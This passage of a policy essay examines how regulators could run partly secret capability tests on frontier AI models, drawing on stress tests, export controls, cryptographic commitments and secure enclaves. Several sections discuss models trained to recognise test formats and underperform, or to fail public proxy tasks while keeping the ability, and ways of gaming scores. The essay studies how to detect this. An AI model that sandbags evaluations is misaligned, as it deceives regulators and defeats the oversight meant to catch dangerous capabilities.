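| Rule | Scores that lead to coverage | Outcome at 46 | True rate 15% | Just under 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
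| Regulator must prove the rate is at least 20% | 50 or more | Not covered | Under 0.1% | 5% | 53% |
| Best estimate decides | 40 or more | Covered | 3% | 53% | 96% |
| Developer must prove the rate is below 20% | 31 or more | Covered | 45% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

The draft rule would release this developer from the statute. It would also miss nearly half of models with a true rate of 25%, which is a serious flaw if those models are dangerous. Placing the burden on the developer would catch almost all of them, but it would also cover 45% of models with a true rate of 15%, which the legislature meant to exclude.

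If a statute does not specify the burden of proof, one still applies in practice. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the default standard in formal hearings before US agencies is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Applying that standard to a test score requires an assumption about how common dangerous models are. If every true rate was equally plausible before the test, a score of 46 makes it about 87% probable that the rate is above 20%, and the regulator easily meets the standard. If most models of this type are known to be far below the threshold, the probability is lower. A developer that assumed the regulator needed 95% confidence, because scientists use that level, could lose a case it expected to win.

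The burden of proof could reasonably vary with the consequence. A duty to report incidents is a minor imposition on a developer, so the best estimate could be enough. For an order that keeps a model off the market, the regulator should have to reach 50. The rule would need to state both cut-offs in advance.

More items would narrow the inconclusive range, but slowly.

| Items in the test | Score that proves the rate is above 20% | Score that proves it is below | Inconclusive range |
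|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 (25%) | 30 (15%) | 31 to 49 |
| 500 | 116 (23.2%) | 84 (16.8%) | 85 to 115 |
| 1,000 | 222 (22.2%) | 178 (17.8%) | 179 to 221 |
| 5,000 | 1,048 (21%) | 953 (19.1%) | 954 to 1,047 |

A model that scored 23% on 500 items would have 115 successes, one short of the number the regulator needs. With 1,000 items it would have 230, enough for the regulator to prove its case, but the test would use every item in the invented bank. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer a partial solution in sequential testing, where testers examine the results as they accumulate and stop once the evidence is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this needs up to 40% fewer trials on average. The stopping rule has to be fixed beforehand, because a regulator that kept testing until it got a high score would eventually get one.

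These cut-offs hold only if each item is separate evidence. If the bank contains groups of five questions about the same experiment, a model that gets one right will probably get the others right. With a correlation of 0.25 within each group, 200 items carry as much information as 100 independent ones, and the regulator would need a score of 28%, or 56 correct answers, to prove its case.

Testing for many capabilities creates a similar problem. If a statute lists ten capabilities and a model is just under the threshold on each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one test will wrongly bring it under the statute. The standard fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error by ten, which raises the cut-off on each test from 50 to 56.

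### Export controls and De Mooy's public screen

Regulators in other fields already publish a standard while keeping part of their assessment secret. De Mooy recommends US export controls as the model for frontier AI. One criterion in the encryption rules, for example, is a symmetric key length of more than 56 bits, which an engineer can check without knowing anything about the NSA's ability to break codes. An exporter who is still unsure can ask the Commerce Department to classify a product.

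Companies can design products around a published number. In October 2022, the department restricted exports to China of powerful AI chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data at 400. A year later, the department restricted such chips too. Nvidia had complied with the original rule, but the government had picked a poor measure of what worried it. Keeping the number secret would not have improved it, although Nvidia would have found it harder to exploit.

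De Mooy proposes that officials keep their classified benchmarks but add a public screen, based on computing power or capability, that shows developers whether they face a review. Officials would update the screen as the technology changed and publish the categories of capability that matter, the standard of evidence and the process the NSA director uses to decide. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the model will need a review.

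Only a screen based on computing power can fully meet that last condition, because a developer often can't know what a model will be able to do until it exists. But De Mooy acknowledges that developers can stay under the screen's threshold, that more efficient methods gradually make it less effective, and that cheap additional training can change a model's abilities without crossing it.

The larger limitation is that a developer could predict the review but not its outcome. If the classified test then imposes duties, the developer still can't know in advance what triggers them. A legislature could solve this by covering every model above the public screen and using the classified test only to release those that turned out to be harmless. A developer would know from the public rule the worst it faced, much as defendants do in Dan-Cohen's example of a secret rule more lenient than the published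 one. The drawback is that the screen would initially cover many harmless models, whose developers would depend on a test they couldn't see to have them released.

### Nuclear plants and car emissions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, publishes a description of the attack a plant must be able to resist. Its rule, 10 CFR 73.1, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may strike from several directions, and may have automatic weapons, explosives, a vehicle bomb and help from an insider. The number of attackers and the size of the bomb appear only in protected documents that the commission gives to the plants.

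The public part is detailed enough to argue about. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, challenged the commission's decision not to require plants to defend against attack from the air. It lost in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), but it could identify the omission and bring the case without knowing any of the secret numbers.

The commission can disclose so much to the plants because they want to stop an attack too, so it needs to keep the details secret only from outsiders. An AI regulator could likewise share the details of a threat with developers, but not live test items, which a developer could misuse. The commission's mock attacks on plants are a better model for test items, because the guards know what kind of attacker to expect but not the plan of attack.

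Emissions regulators have to deal with companies that want to deceive them. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on only then. The test's driving cycle is public. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A week later, the agency told manufacturers that it would add tests with other driving cycles, but did not say what they were.

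The emission limits stayed public and unchanged. The agency's regulations already allowed it to investigate a possible defeat device by testing cars under any conditions reasonably expected in normal use. A bad result on an unannounced cycle therefore starts an investigation into why the car behaves differently, and the manufacturer gets a chance to explain. Some differences have innocent causes, such as software that protects a cold engine.

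A developer could similarly train a model to recognise the format of a capability test and do badly on it. A regulator could check for this by disguising some items as ordinary customer requests. If a model scored 12% in the official format and 30% in the disguised one, the regulator would have good grounds to investigate. To avoid the problem in *Chrysler*, the regulator should announce that it uses such variations and limit them to conditions that real users would create. It should not treat the 30% score alone as a finding that the model is covered.

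### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The Federal Reserve's stress tests of large American banks are the best precedent for a partly secret test with direct legal consequences. Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury in 2009 and is now a Federal Reserve governor, recalled in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that the tests began that year as an ad hoc effort to restore confidence in the banks. Since 2020, the results have helped to set each large bank's capital requirement, the cushion it must hold against losses.

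The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains how staff imagine a severe recession and use 21 component models to project each bank's income and losses over nine quarters. A bank's "stress capital buffer" is the fall from its starting capital ratio to its lowest projected ratio, plus four quarters of planned dividends. If the ratio fell from 12% to 8.5% and the dividends equaled 0.5% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, the buffer would be 4% of those assets.

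Banks learned the recession scenario by February 15 each year. From 2019 they also had an outline of the models and a list of the main variables, but not enough detail to calculate how a change in their business would affect their buffer. This was almost the reverse of a capability test with secret items, because the banks knew the questions but not the scoring rule.

On December 23, 2024, the Federal Reserve announced that it would seek comment on its models. Bank trade groups sued the next day, complaining that the opaque models produced volatile results (Hintze, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, later said she was disappointed that it had taken a lawsuit to get the board to act. She also criticised the "absence of any meaningful appeals process" (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The announcement came before the suit, which suggests that the threat of a suit mattered at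 least as much as the suit itself.

In October 2025 the board published the equations, variables and coefficients of its models, with its reasons for choosing them and the alternatives it had considered. It proposed to publish this information every year and to answer substantive comments on any material change before making it. It expected the disclosures to help banks plan, outsiders suggest improvements and investors understand the banks' risks.

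Barr, the only dissenter, predicted "overly optimistic projections", partly because banks would game the models. A bank that knows the coefficients can move into assets whose losses the models underestimate. Barr also feared that staff would no longer be able to adjust the models quickly as banks took on new risks. He added in his dissenting statement (Federal Reserve, 2025) that if disclosure proved a mistake, the board could not undo it until the models had changed materially.

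Some evidence for the objection about delay soon followed. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept the banks' existing buffers in place until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that reflected public feedback. Barr (2026) dissented again, arguing that this was the stagnation he had warned of, since the 2026 test would have captured the banks' current risks. The decision shows that public comment takes time, but one year without new buffers during a change of system doesn't prove that the models will stagnate.

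The board adopted the reforms by six votes to one on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). According to Bao Yilong's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (2026), a Chinese news report, the board will average two years of results from 2028. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the worse result will count, which should make it harder to prepare for just one shock.

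The gaming objection is weaker for a capability test whose items stay secret. A bank with the full models and the scenario can calculate its result in advance, whereas a developer with the scoring rule, the task mix and the threshold can only estimate its result without the test items. A regulator could therefore publish more of the scoring than the Federal Reserve did before 2025, with less risk of gaming.

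Ossification is a more serious concern in AI, where a year's delay could make a test obsolete. The board's distinction between material and other changes offers a partial solution. A regulator could replace individual test items at any time, provided the new ones fitted the published description, but would have to invite comment before changing the threshold, the task mix or the scoring. It might also need the power to make urgent changes, which would lapse unless it justified them within a few months.

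Barr's own alternative was to stop using the stress test to set binding capital requirements, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official quoted by Bao, similarly wants the stress test to be a flexible tool for finding weaknesses. For AI, officials would use the secret test only to choose what to examine, as the tax authorities use their secret formula, and a published standard would set the legal duty. Officials could then change the secret test without much warning, but the published standard would have to identify dangerous models fairly well by itself.

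### A public proxy for classified knowledge

Some capabilities are so sensitive that even an accurate description of them might be classified. A regulator would then need a substitute it could show developers, and the nearest working example concerns nuclear weapons. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile, built a program called a classifier that sorts conversations with Claude into worrying and harmless ones.

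NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of risk indicators that separate conversations about weapons from those about nuclear power, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to read it, and the team turned it into a classifier.

The NNSA's knowledge was classified and Anthropic's conversations with users were private, so neither could show the other its best evidence. They used invented test prompts instead, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic generated the prompts from NNSA examples and ran them through the classifier, and the agency checked whether the results matched the correct labels.

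The classifier detected 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The false-alarm result rests on a small sample. If every error was a missed dangerous prompt, these percentages imply that only about a quarter of the prompts, or roughly 80 out of 300, were harmless. With no false alarms among 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, at 95% confidence.

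Even a much lower rate could matter, because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then flag more than ten harmless conversations for each dangerous one it caught. When Anthropic used the classifier on real traffic, it flagged some harmless discussions of events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviewed groups of flagged conversations together, identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

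The project shows that an agency can turn secret knowledge into something a company can use, and can check the result without revealing what it knows. But it is still some way from a public legal standard, because the indicators went to one company, not the public, and the classifier assesses what users and Claude discuss rather than what Claude can do. Mistakes also had mild consequences, since Anthropic could recheck any flagged conversation. A developer would expect more evidence before its legal duties depended on a similar tool.

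For a capability test, the equivalent would be a public set of harmless tasks whose scores predict scores on the classified test. Officials with clearance would run both tests on a range of models and publish how closely the results agreed. Developers could then run the public tasks themselves.

### When the proxy drifts

A public proxy can match the secret test when the regulator introduces it but become misleading later. Developers may train on the public tasks, which raises their public scores while their secret scores stay the same. Developers who want to avoid coverage may instead train their models to fail the public tasks while keeping the underlying ability. Conditions can also change, as when a news event altered what people asked Claude about nuclear weapons.

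The regulator may cause the drift by adding harder or more realistic items to the secret test and forgetting to update the public version. Developers would then prepare for a standard that no longer applied. This is the worst kind of drift legally, because the regulator's published tasks would be evidence that it had misled developers.

Drift is hard to detect from a single model near the threshold, because its scores on two equivalent 200-item tests would differ by eight percentage points or more about one time in 20 by chance. With ten models, each tested on fresh items, the regulator could detect an average gap of about 2.5 points. It should run this comparison on a fixed schedule and publish the gap, which reveals nothing about the items.

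The rule also has to specify which test prevails when they disagree. If the secret test always prevails, the public tasks are only practice, and the developer bears the whole risk that the two tests drift apart. If the public test prevails, developers have excellent notice, but a dangerous model can escape regulation by doing badly on tasks that everyone has seen. A sensible compromise would protect a developer that tested its model honestly on the current public tasks and got a result clearly below the threshold. The regulator could not penalise the developer for anything it did before learning the secret result, but could impose duties from then on. This would fit *General Electric*, where the company lost on the rule's meaning but did not have to pay the fine.

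## Keeping a secret test fixed, fresh and free of leaks

A developer whose model scores 23% on hidden items may suspect that officials added questions they knew its model could answer, or relaxed the marking after seeing the first results. The regulator can rule out most of this without showing the developer any items. It also has to protect the test from leaks and from gradual exposure through normal use, because a developer learns a little about the items from each result it receives.

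### Committing to the test in advance

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) examines how officials who use secret computer rules to make decisions could show that they applied the same rule to everyone. Its main tool is a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Officials publish the commitment before they decide anything, for instance in the Federal Register, and open it later if a court asks.

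The simplest commitment uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file changes the string completely, and there is no publicly known way to recover the file from the string or build a second file that produces the same string. In the invented case, the procedure could run as follows.

1. The regulator numbers its 1,000 items and puts them in one file with the answer keys, the marking instructions, the scoring program and the program that will select the items.
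2. It adds a salt, which is a long random number that it keeps secret, computes the hash of the whole file and publishes the hash with a date and version number.
3. The developer submits its model with a hash of the model's weights, so neither side can make a substitution later.
4. At a time announced beforehand, both sides take a random number, the seed, from a public source. The selection program turns the seed into a list of 200 item numbers.
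5. The regulator runs the test and records the items, answers and grades.
6. If the developer disputes the result, a reviewer with access to the file and the salt recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one. The reviewer then reruns the selection program with the public seed and checks that the regulator used those 200 items.

The salt prevents guessing. Nobody could guess 1,000 biology questions, but a scoring rule might have only a few plausible versions. Without a salt, anyone could hash each version and look for a match. The regulator can also hash every item separately with its own salt. When it retires an item, it can publish the item and its salt so that anyone can confirm the item was in the bank on the stated date.

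A regulator that chose the seed could influence the result. A model that can solve 195 of the 1,000 items (19.5%) has about a 2% chance of scoring 50 or more, the cut-off in the draft rule, in a single random draw of 200. If the regulator privately tried 20 seeds and reported the highest score, that score would be 50 or more about a third of the time. Kroll and colleagues call this "shopping" for random values.

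One public source of random numbers is NIST's "beacon", which publishes new random data every few minutes. Kroll and colleagues note that some people distrust it because the NSA appears to have planted a weakness in an earlier NIST standard for generating random numbers. That distrust would be a problem if the NSA also ran the test. The regulator could instead combine the beacon's number with one from the developer and one of its own, provided both commit to their numbers before the beacon publishes. Nobody can then predict the seed as long as one of the three numbers is truly random.

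A regulator should publish the hash before it has access to the model. Otherwise, it could find out what the model does well and fill the bank with such tasks before committing to the bank's contents. *Accountable Algorithms* gives a similar example, in which a corrupt tax authority picks the people it wants to audit and then writes a rule that fits their returns.

A dishonest regulator could also commit to several banks and later reveal whichever suited it, so the published hashes should form one numbered series with only one version in force at a time. If the regulator loses the salt or refuses to reveal it, nobody can check the bank against its hash. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could then assume the worst about the contents, as courts do when a party destroys evidence. An AI statute could void any result that cannot be verified.

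A matching hash proves that the questions stayed the same for everyone tested, but not that they make a valid test. The hash would still match if the questions were ambiguous. It also doesn't show that human graders followed the marking instructions.

Officials can also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A regulator could use one to show that the committed scoring rule, applied to the committed grades, gives the published result. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a record-keeping system on this principle, in which outsiders could verify that secret records comply with secret rules and that nobody has backdated them. This would help against favouritism but would not give fair notice, because the rules would stay secret.

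### How feedback wears a test out

In machine learning, a holdout set is data that developers keep out of training so they can check a finished model on it. The first check is reliable, but if developers repeatedly adjust the model in response to the results and check again, the model gradually fits the quirks of that set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how to measure and limit this overfitting in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*.

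Scores alone can reveal information about a test's hidden answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on online competitions in which entrants see the test questions but not the answers. An entrant submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the sets that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. The sets it keeps match the true answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small gains. With 200 questions and 200 random submissions, an entrant that knew nothing about the subject could expect to score about 70% on those questions, but would still get 50% on fresh ones.

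A developer that can't see the items can't run this attack, but it can submit several versions of its model and keep the one with the luckiest score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that one leading AI company tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and published the best scorer. A developer trying to avoid legal duties would keep the lowest scorer. A version with a true success rate of 25% has about a 4% chance of scoring below 20% on 200 items. With 27 such versions and independent results, the chance that at least one scores below 20% is about two in three. The real chance would be lower because closely related versions tend to fail the same items.

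Dwork and colleagues' argument bounds the damage whatever the developer does. It starts with a model that the developer chose without any feedback. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, the probability that the model's score on *n* items differs from its true success rate by at least ε in a given direction is at most e^(−2*n*ε²).

Now suppose the developer has already received *k* pass-or-fail answers from the same items. There are at most 2^*k* possible sequences of answers, so any plan for responding to them leads to at most 2^*k* different final models. The chance that at least one of these has a misleading score is no more than the sum of their separate chances, 2^*k* × e^(−2*n*ε²). Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for ε with 200 items gives

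ε = √((*k* ln 2 + ln(1/0.05)) / (2 × 200)).

The same reasoning applies to more detailed feedback, with the number of possible messages in place of 2^*k*. An exact score on 200 items has 201 possible values, so it can reveal more than seven pass-or-fail answers can.

| What the developer has already learned from the same 200 items | Possible messages | Margin of error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
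| Nothing | 1 | 8.7 points |
| Five pass-or-fail answers | 32 | 12.7 points |
| Ten pass-or-fail answers | 1,024 | 15.8 points |
| One exact score | 201 | 14.4 points |
| Two exact scores | 40,401 | 18.4 points |
| Which items its model passed, once | 2^200 | 59.5 points |

After ten pass-or-fail answers, a score of 19% no longer rules out a true rate of nearly 35%. Restoring the 8.7-point margin would take 663 test items.

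The formula assumes that the items are independent random draws from the class of tasks and that the developer has learned nothing about them except the answers counted in *k*. A leaked item, a grader's passing remark or a result shared by another company would break the second assumption. The formula also describes the worst case. Even with no feedback, its margin is wider than the five points between the 20% threshold and the draft rule's cut-off of 50 items, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any true rate.

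Real developers may do much less damage. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in one competition and found little overfitting. They suggest that people learn little about the test data if they only ask whether their latest version clearly beats their previous best. But those teams wanted a good final ranking on separate data, whereas a developer facing a legal trigger may care only about its score on the regulator's items.

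Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, enforces this restraint. It announces a new score only if a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The worst-case error then grows very slowly with the number of submissions, while with exact scores it grows with the square root of that number. For a developer that has made its model safer and wants a retest, a regulator could reverse the rule and announce a new score only if it is lower than the last announced score by the margin. With a margin of five percentage points, a model that started at 23% could get at most four new scores, however often the developer applied.

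Under Thresholdout, another method from Dwork and colleagues, the developer would first state its own estimate of the score. If the secret score is close to that estimate, the regulator confirms this and reveals nothing more. Otherwise, the regulator gives the secret score with random noise added. This suits a developer that has practised on public tasks, although the general theorem behind the method gives no guarantee for a test set as small as 200 items.

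These limits should apply to a developer and its affiliates together. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant controls. A company with five subsidiaries, each entitled to its own retests, would have an advantage similar to that of an entrant with five accounts.

The most reliable solution is to use new items for each retest, which resets *k* to zero. The regulator must draw them from the unused items, because a second random draw of 200 from a full bank of 1,000 would repeat about 40 of the first 200. A bank of that size therefore provides five tests with no items in common.

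A developer cannot contest a score it hasn't seen, so limiting feedback conflicts with due process. The regulator can reconcile the two by giving only pass-or-fail answers to developers that want an informal check, and giving the exact score and reasons once it has made a binding decision. It should then stop using those 200 items for that developer. Competition organisers do something similar. In the competition Blum and Hardt studied, 3,600 examples supplied the scores that entrants saw during the contest, and another 8,400 decided the final ranking.

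### Custody, leaks and retirement

Three jobs require access to the test items: writing them, storing them and running the test. If 20 writers each produce 50 items and never see one another's work, a careless writer can expose only 5% of the items. The custodian stores the full file and the salt but has no reason to deal with developers. Testers need only the items drawn for the current test. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses prompts written under strict non-disclosure terms. MLCommons did not share them widely even with the working groups that defined the hazards, and it keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has processed.

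Running a secret test can leak it. Trask and colleagues point out that an evaluator who uses a developer's ordinary online interface sends the developer every prompt in readable form. The developer may promise not to keep records, but the evaluator has to take that on trust. A cautious regulator would treat test items as exposed to a developer once they had passed through its systems.

To detect leaks, the regulator can write fresh items to the same specification as the old ones and test models on both sets. It should look for score gaps in either direction, because a developer may have trained its model to fail the old items. It should also run both sets on an older model whose weights were frozen before either set was written. If that model also scores lower on the fresh items, the two sets differ in difficulty.

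This method often misses small leaks. The 40 leaked items in the earlier example raised the model's expected score by only five points, and scores on two leak-free sets of 200 items often differ by that much by chance. A standard significance test would detect the leak only about one time in four. If the regulator wrote each fresh item to closely match an old one, that chance might rise to about four in ten. Pooling results from several models could raise it further, but would make a leak that reached only one developer harder to detect.

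The regulator should retire an item once a developer has seen it in a dispute, once it has evidence of a leak, or once nearly every model passes the item. Retiring an item changes the bank, so the regulator must publish a new hash. It must also keep the old version of the bank and its salt until every dispute over a result from that version is finished, which could take years.

### Separating the standard-setter from the assessor

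Hashes and random draws don't help much if the agency that set the threshold also runs the test, grades it and investigates complaints. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) makes this objection to Executive Order 14409. The federation reads the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, although the order does not expressly grant the second power. The federation argues that if one agency does both, nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch errors.

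The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. The Federation accepts that the extra step would take time and money but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts.

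This would make the assessors independent of developers but less clearly independent of the NSA. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, and it sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre on the list. A developer that suspected the agency of bias would want an assessor with a different sponsor. The proposal would still be an improvement, because if an official overruled an assessor, a court could later read the assessor's written finding. The assessor could also keep its own copy of the committed file, so the NSA could not alter or lose the only one.

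### Testing inside secure hardware

Even with a trusted assessor, the developer doesn't want to hand over its model's weights, which may be its most valuable asset, and the assessor doesn't want to send its test items to the developer. A secure enclave lets them run the test without giving either to the other side. The enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the company operating the machine can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it has loaded, using a key that depends on secrets the manufacturer built in. This signature, known as attestation, lets each party check what the software will do with its items or weights before sending them.

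In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, one party rents and starts the enclave, and both check the attestation. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its items. Each approves the other's code, the enclave runs the test, and the results go only to the people they have agreed on. Either side can also black out parts of its code if the software confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data outside. The one special power of the party that started the enclave is to switch it off, so for a mandatory test that party should not be the developer.

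Google DeepMind staff announced a trial of this method in August 2026 (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit evaluator, tested it on AILuminate prompts from the unused reserve. According to Trask and colleagues, this was the first time two organisations had used an enclave to keep a commercial model and a private benchmark secret from each other. Citing an earlier Nvidia figure, they put the extra computing at less than 5%, and they found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

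The trial relied on Google more than a regulator should. An enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, but in this trial Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Rewriting the model to use only open-source components would have been too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. A regulator could solve part of this problem by renting the enclave from a company that doesn't compete in AI.

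Enclaves are also vulnerable to anyone who can open the machine. In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks that use a small device fitted between a computer's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both work because current enclaves always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, and that fixing this requires new hardware. The attacks need physical access, so the machine should be kept in a guarded building that neither the developer nor the regulator controls. Attestation has the same limit as the hash of the item bank. It proves which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains.

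Costs have fallen quickly. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, tested a small Llama model in an enclave that could not use a graphics processor. Running the model on ordinary processors cost about 22 times as much per word as using a graphics processor, and the enclave roughly doubled that cost. They also had to compress the model to fit. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full version on a graphics processor. A difference that large could decide whether a statute covers a model, so a regulator should not accept a compressed substitute. Newer hardware makes compression less necessary. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection that extends across the several linked graphics processors that large models need.

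Schnabl and colleagues also show how to verify that a developer released the same model the regulator tested, which matters for a legal trigger. Their enclave publishes a signed record linking hashes of the model, test code and test items to the result. If the released model also runs in an enclave, users can check it against that record.

But a regulator needs more than an automatic score. Under the draft rule, testers may spend 80 hours adapting prompts and tools. They need to see the model's responses to do this, so the enclave has to release some of its output, as it did in the Google trial, where AVERI staff did the grading. Some evaluators also want to examine a model's internal calculations for abilities it may be hiding. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a way to do this without revealing the weights and judges the enclave hardware ready for use, but the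 software evaluators would need exists only as a design.

### What cryptographic proofs can add

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust a chip maker. The developer commits to its weights, runs the model on the test items and attaches a proof that the committed model produced those answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. But the developer sees the items, because it has to run the model on them. The method could therefore work for a final test on items that the regulator is about to retire. For items it wants to use again, the regulator would still need an enclave or another form of encryption.

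Until recently, such proofs took too long for all but very small tests. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving one answer of 2,000 tokens (word fragments) from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days. At that rate, 200 answers would take ten years on one machine. The estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, but newer systems can prove a whole answer at once. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists one that handles up to 174 tokens a minute, or about 38 hours for the same 200 answers, but with a model roughly a hundredth of the size. It also lists a figure from the company Attestable of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, which would cut the time to about two hours.

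Proving time rises more slowly than model size. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a model with 104 times as many parameters took only 8.3 times as long, though the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and the biggest current models have more than a trillion. Faster methods check only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports preparing such a proof in milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof for the same kind of model. However, the partial proof has to include some of the model's weights, so a developer that agreed to hundreds of these checks would want to know how much of its model they revealed in total.

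## Letting the developer's experts see the test under restriction

A published hash can prove that the regulator used the test it committed to, but someone still has to read the model's answers to check whether the graders marked them correctly. The developer has the strongest reason to do this, but it is also the party the regulator least wants to show the answers to, because the test material could end up in its training data. Trusted-expert access is a compromise in which named experts examine the secret material and promise not to pass it on.

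### What an expert could find in the invented case

Suppose that in the invented case the best estimate decides whether the statute applies, so the model's 46 successes bring it under the statute. A biologist working for the developer then reads the answers and shows that eight of the 46 did not deserve credit. If the questions were sound but the answers were incomplete, the regulator should count those eight as failures, leaving 38 successes out of 200, or 19%. If the questions were faulty, the regulator should remove them from the test, leaving 38 out of 192, or 19.8%. Either way, the statute no longer covers the model.

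A summary would not have revealed this. It might include the score, the margin of error, the tools, the number of attempts and how often the two graders agreed, but all of these could be the same whether the eight answers were right or wrong. Two graders can agree perfectly when they follow the same faulty answer key. Checking a small sample wouldn't be enough either. An expert who read ten of the 46 answers at random would find fewer than two of the errors on average, and none about 12% of the time. Finding one or two would justify a full review but would not reverse the decision.

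The expert also has to read the 154 answers marked as failures. Someone paid by the developer has no reason to look for mistakes there, but finding two answers wrongly marked as failures would raise the corrected score from 38 to 40, which is exactly 20% and enough for coverage. Removing faulty questions can have the same effect. If two more questions were faulty and the model had failed both, the rate would be 38 of 190, again exactly 20%. The expert should therefore regrade all 200 answers without knowing which ones the model passed. The regulator should decide before the regrading which faults lead to a new grade and which to removal, because afterwards both sides will know which remedy helps them.

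### Detroit Edison and the union's psychologist

The leading American case on showing a secret test to an opponent's expert is the Supreme Court's *Detroit Edison Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1979). It concerned an employer's duty under a labour statute to give a union the information it needs to represent employees, rather than due process.

In 1971 Detroit Edison, a Michigan power company, invited applications for six jobs maintaining instruments at its Monroe plant. Ten employees from a union's bargaining unit applied, but none reached the cut-off of 10.3 on the company's aptitude tests, and the company filled the jobs from outside the unit. The union's contract favoured senior employees unless applicants' abilities differed significantly, so the union took the dispute to arbitration and asked for the test materials.

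The company handed over a good deal, including studies of how well the tests predicted job performance, sample questions, its scoring procedures and the scores without names. It withheld the actual test questions, the answer sheets and the names attached to the scores. Later it offered to give the questions and answer sheets to an industrial psychologist of the union's choice. The union refused, saying it should not have to hire an outsider for ordinary grievance work. The National Labor Relations Board then ordered the company to give everything directly to the union, but barred the union from copying the tests or revealing them to employees who might take them.

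The Supreme Court voted five to four to reject the order to hand over the tests. It held that restrictions on the union were "only as effective as the sanctions available to enforce them". It doubted that a court could hold the union in contempt for ignoring them, because the union had not been a party to the enforcement case. And the union would not be accountable for the most likely harm, an accidental leak. The Court also held that the company could require employees' consent before disclosing their individual scores. A month later, in *National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company* (1979), the Sixth Circuit refused to enforce the order for direct delivery.

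Justice Byron White argued in dissent that the union had no good reason to leak the tests, because a leak would have damaged its relationship with the company and angered members who had qualified fairly. He also objected that the cost of a psychologist might lead a union to give up on useful information, and that the arrangement gave an outsider a share of the work that Congress had assigned to the union.

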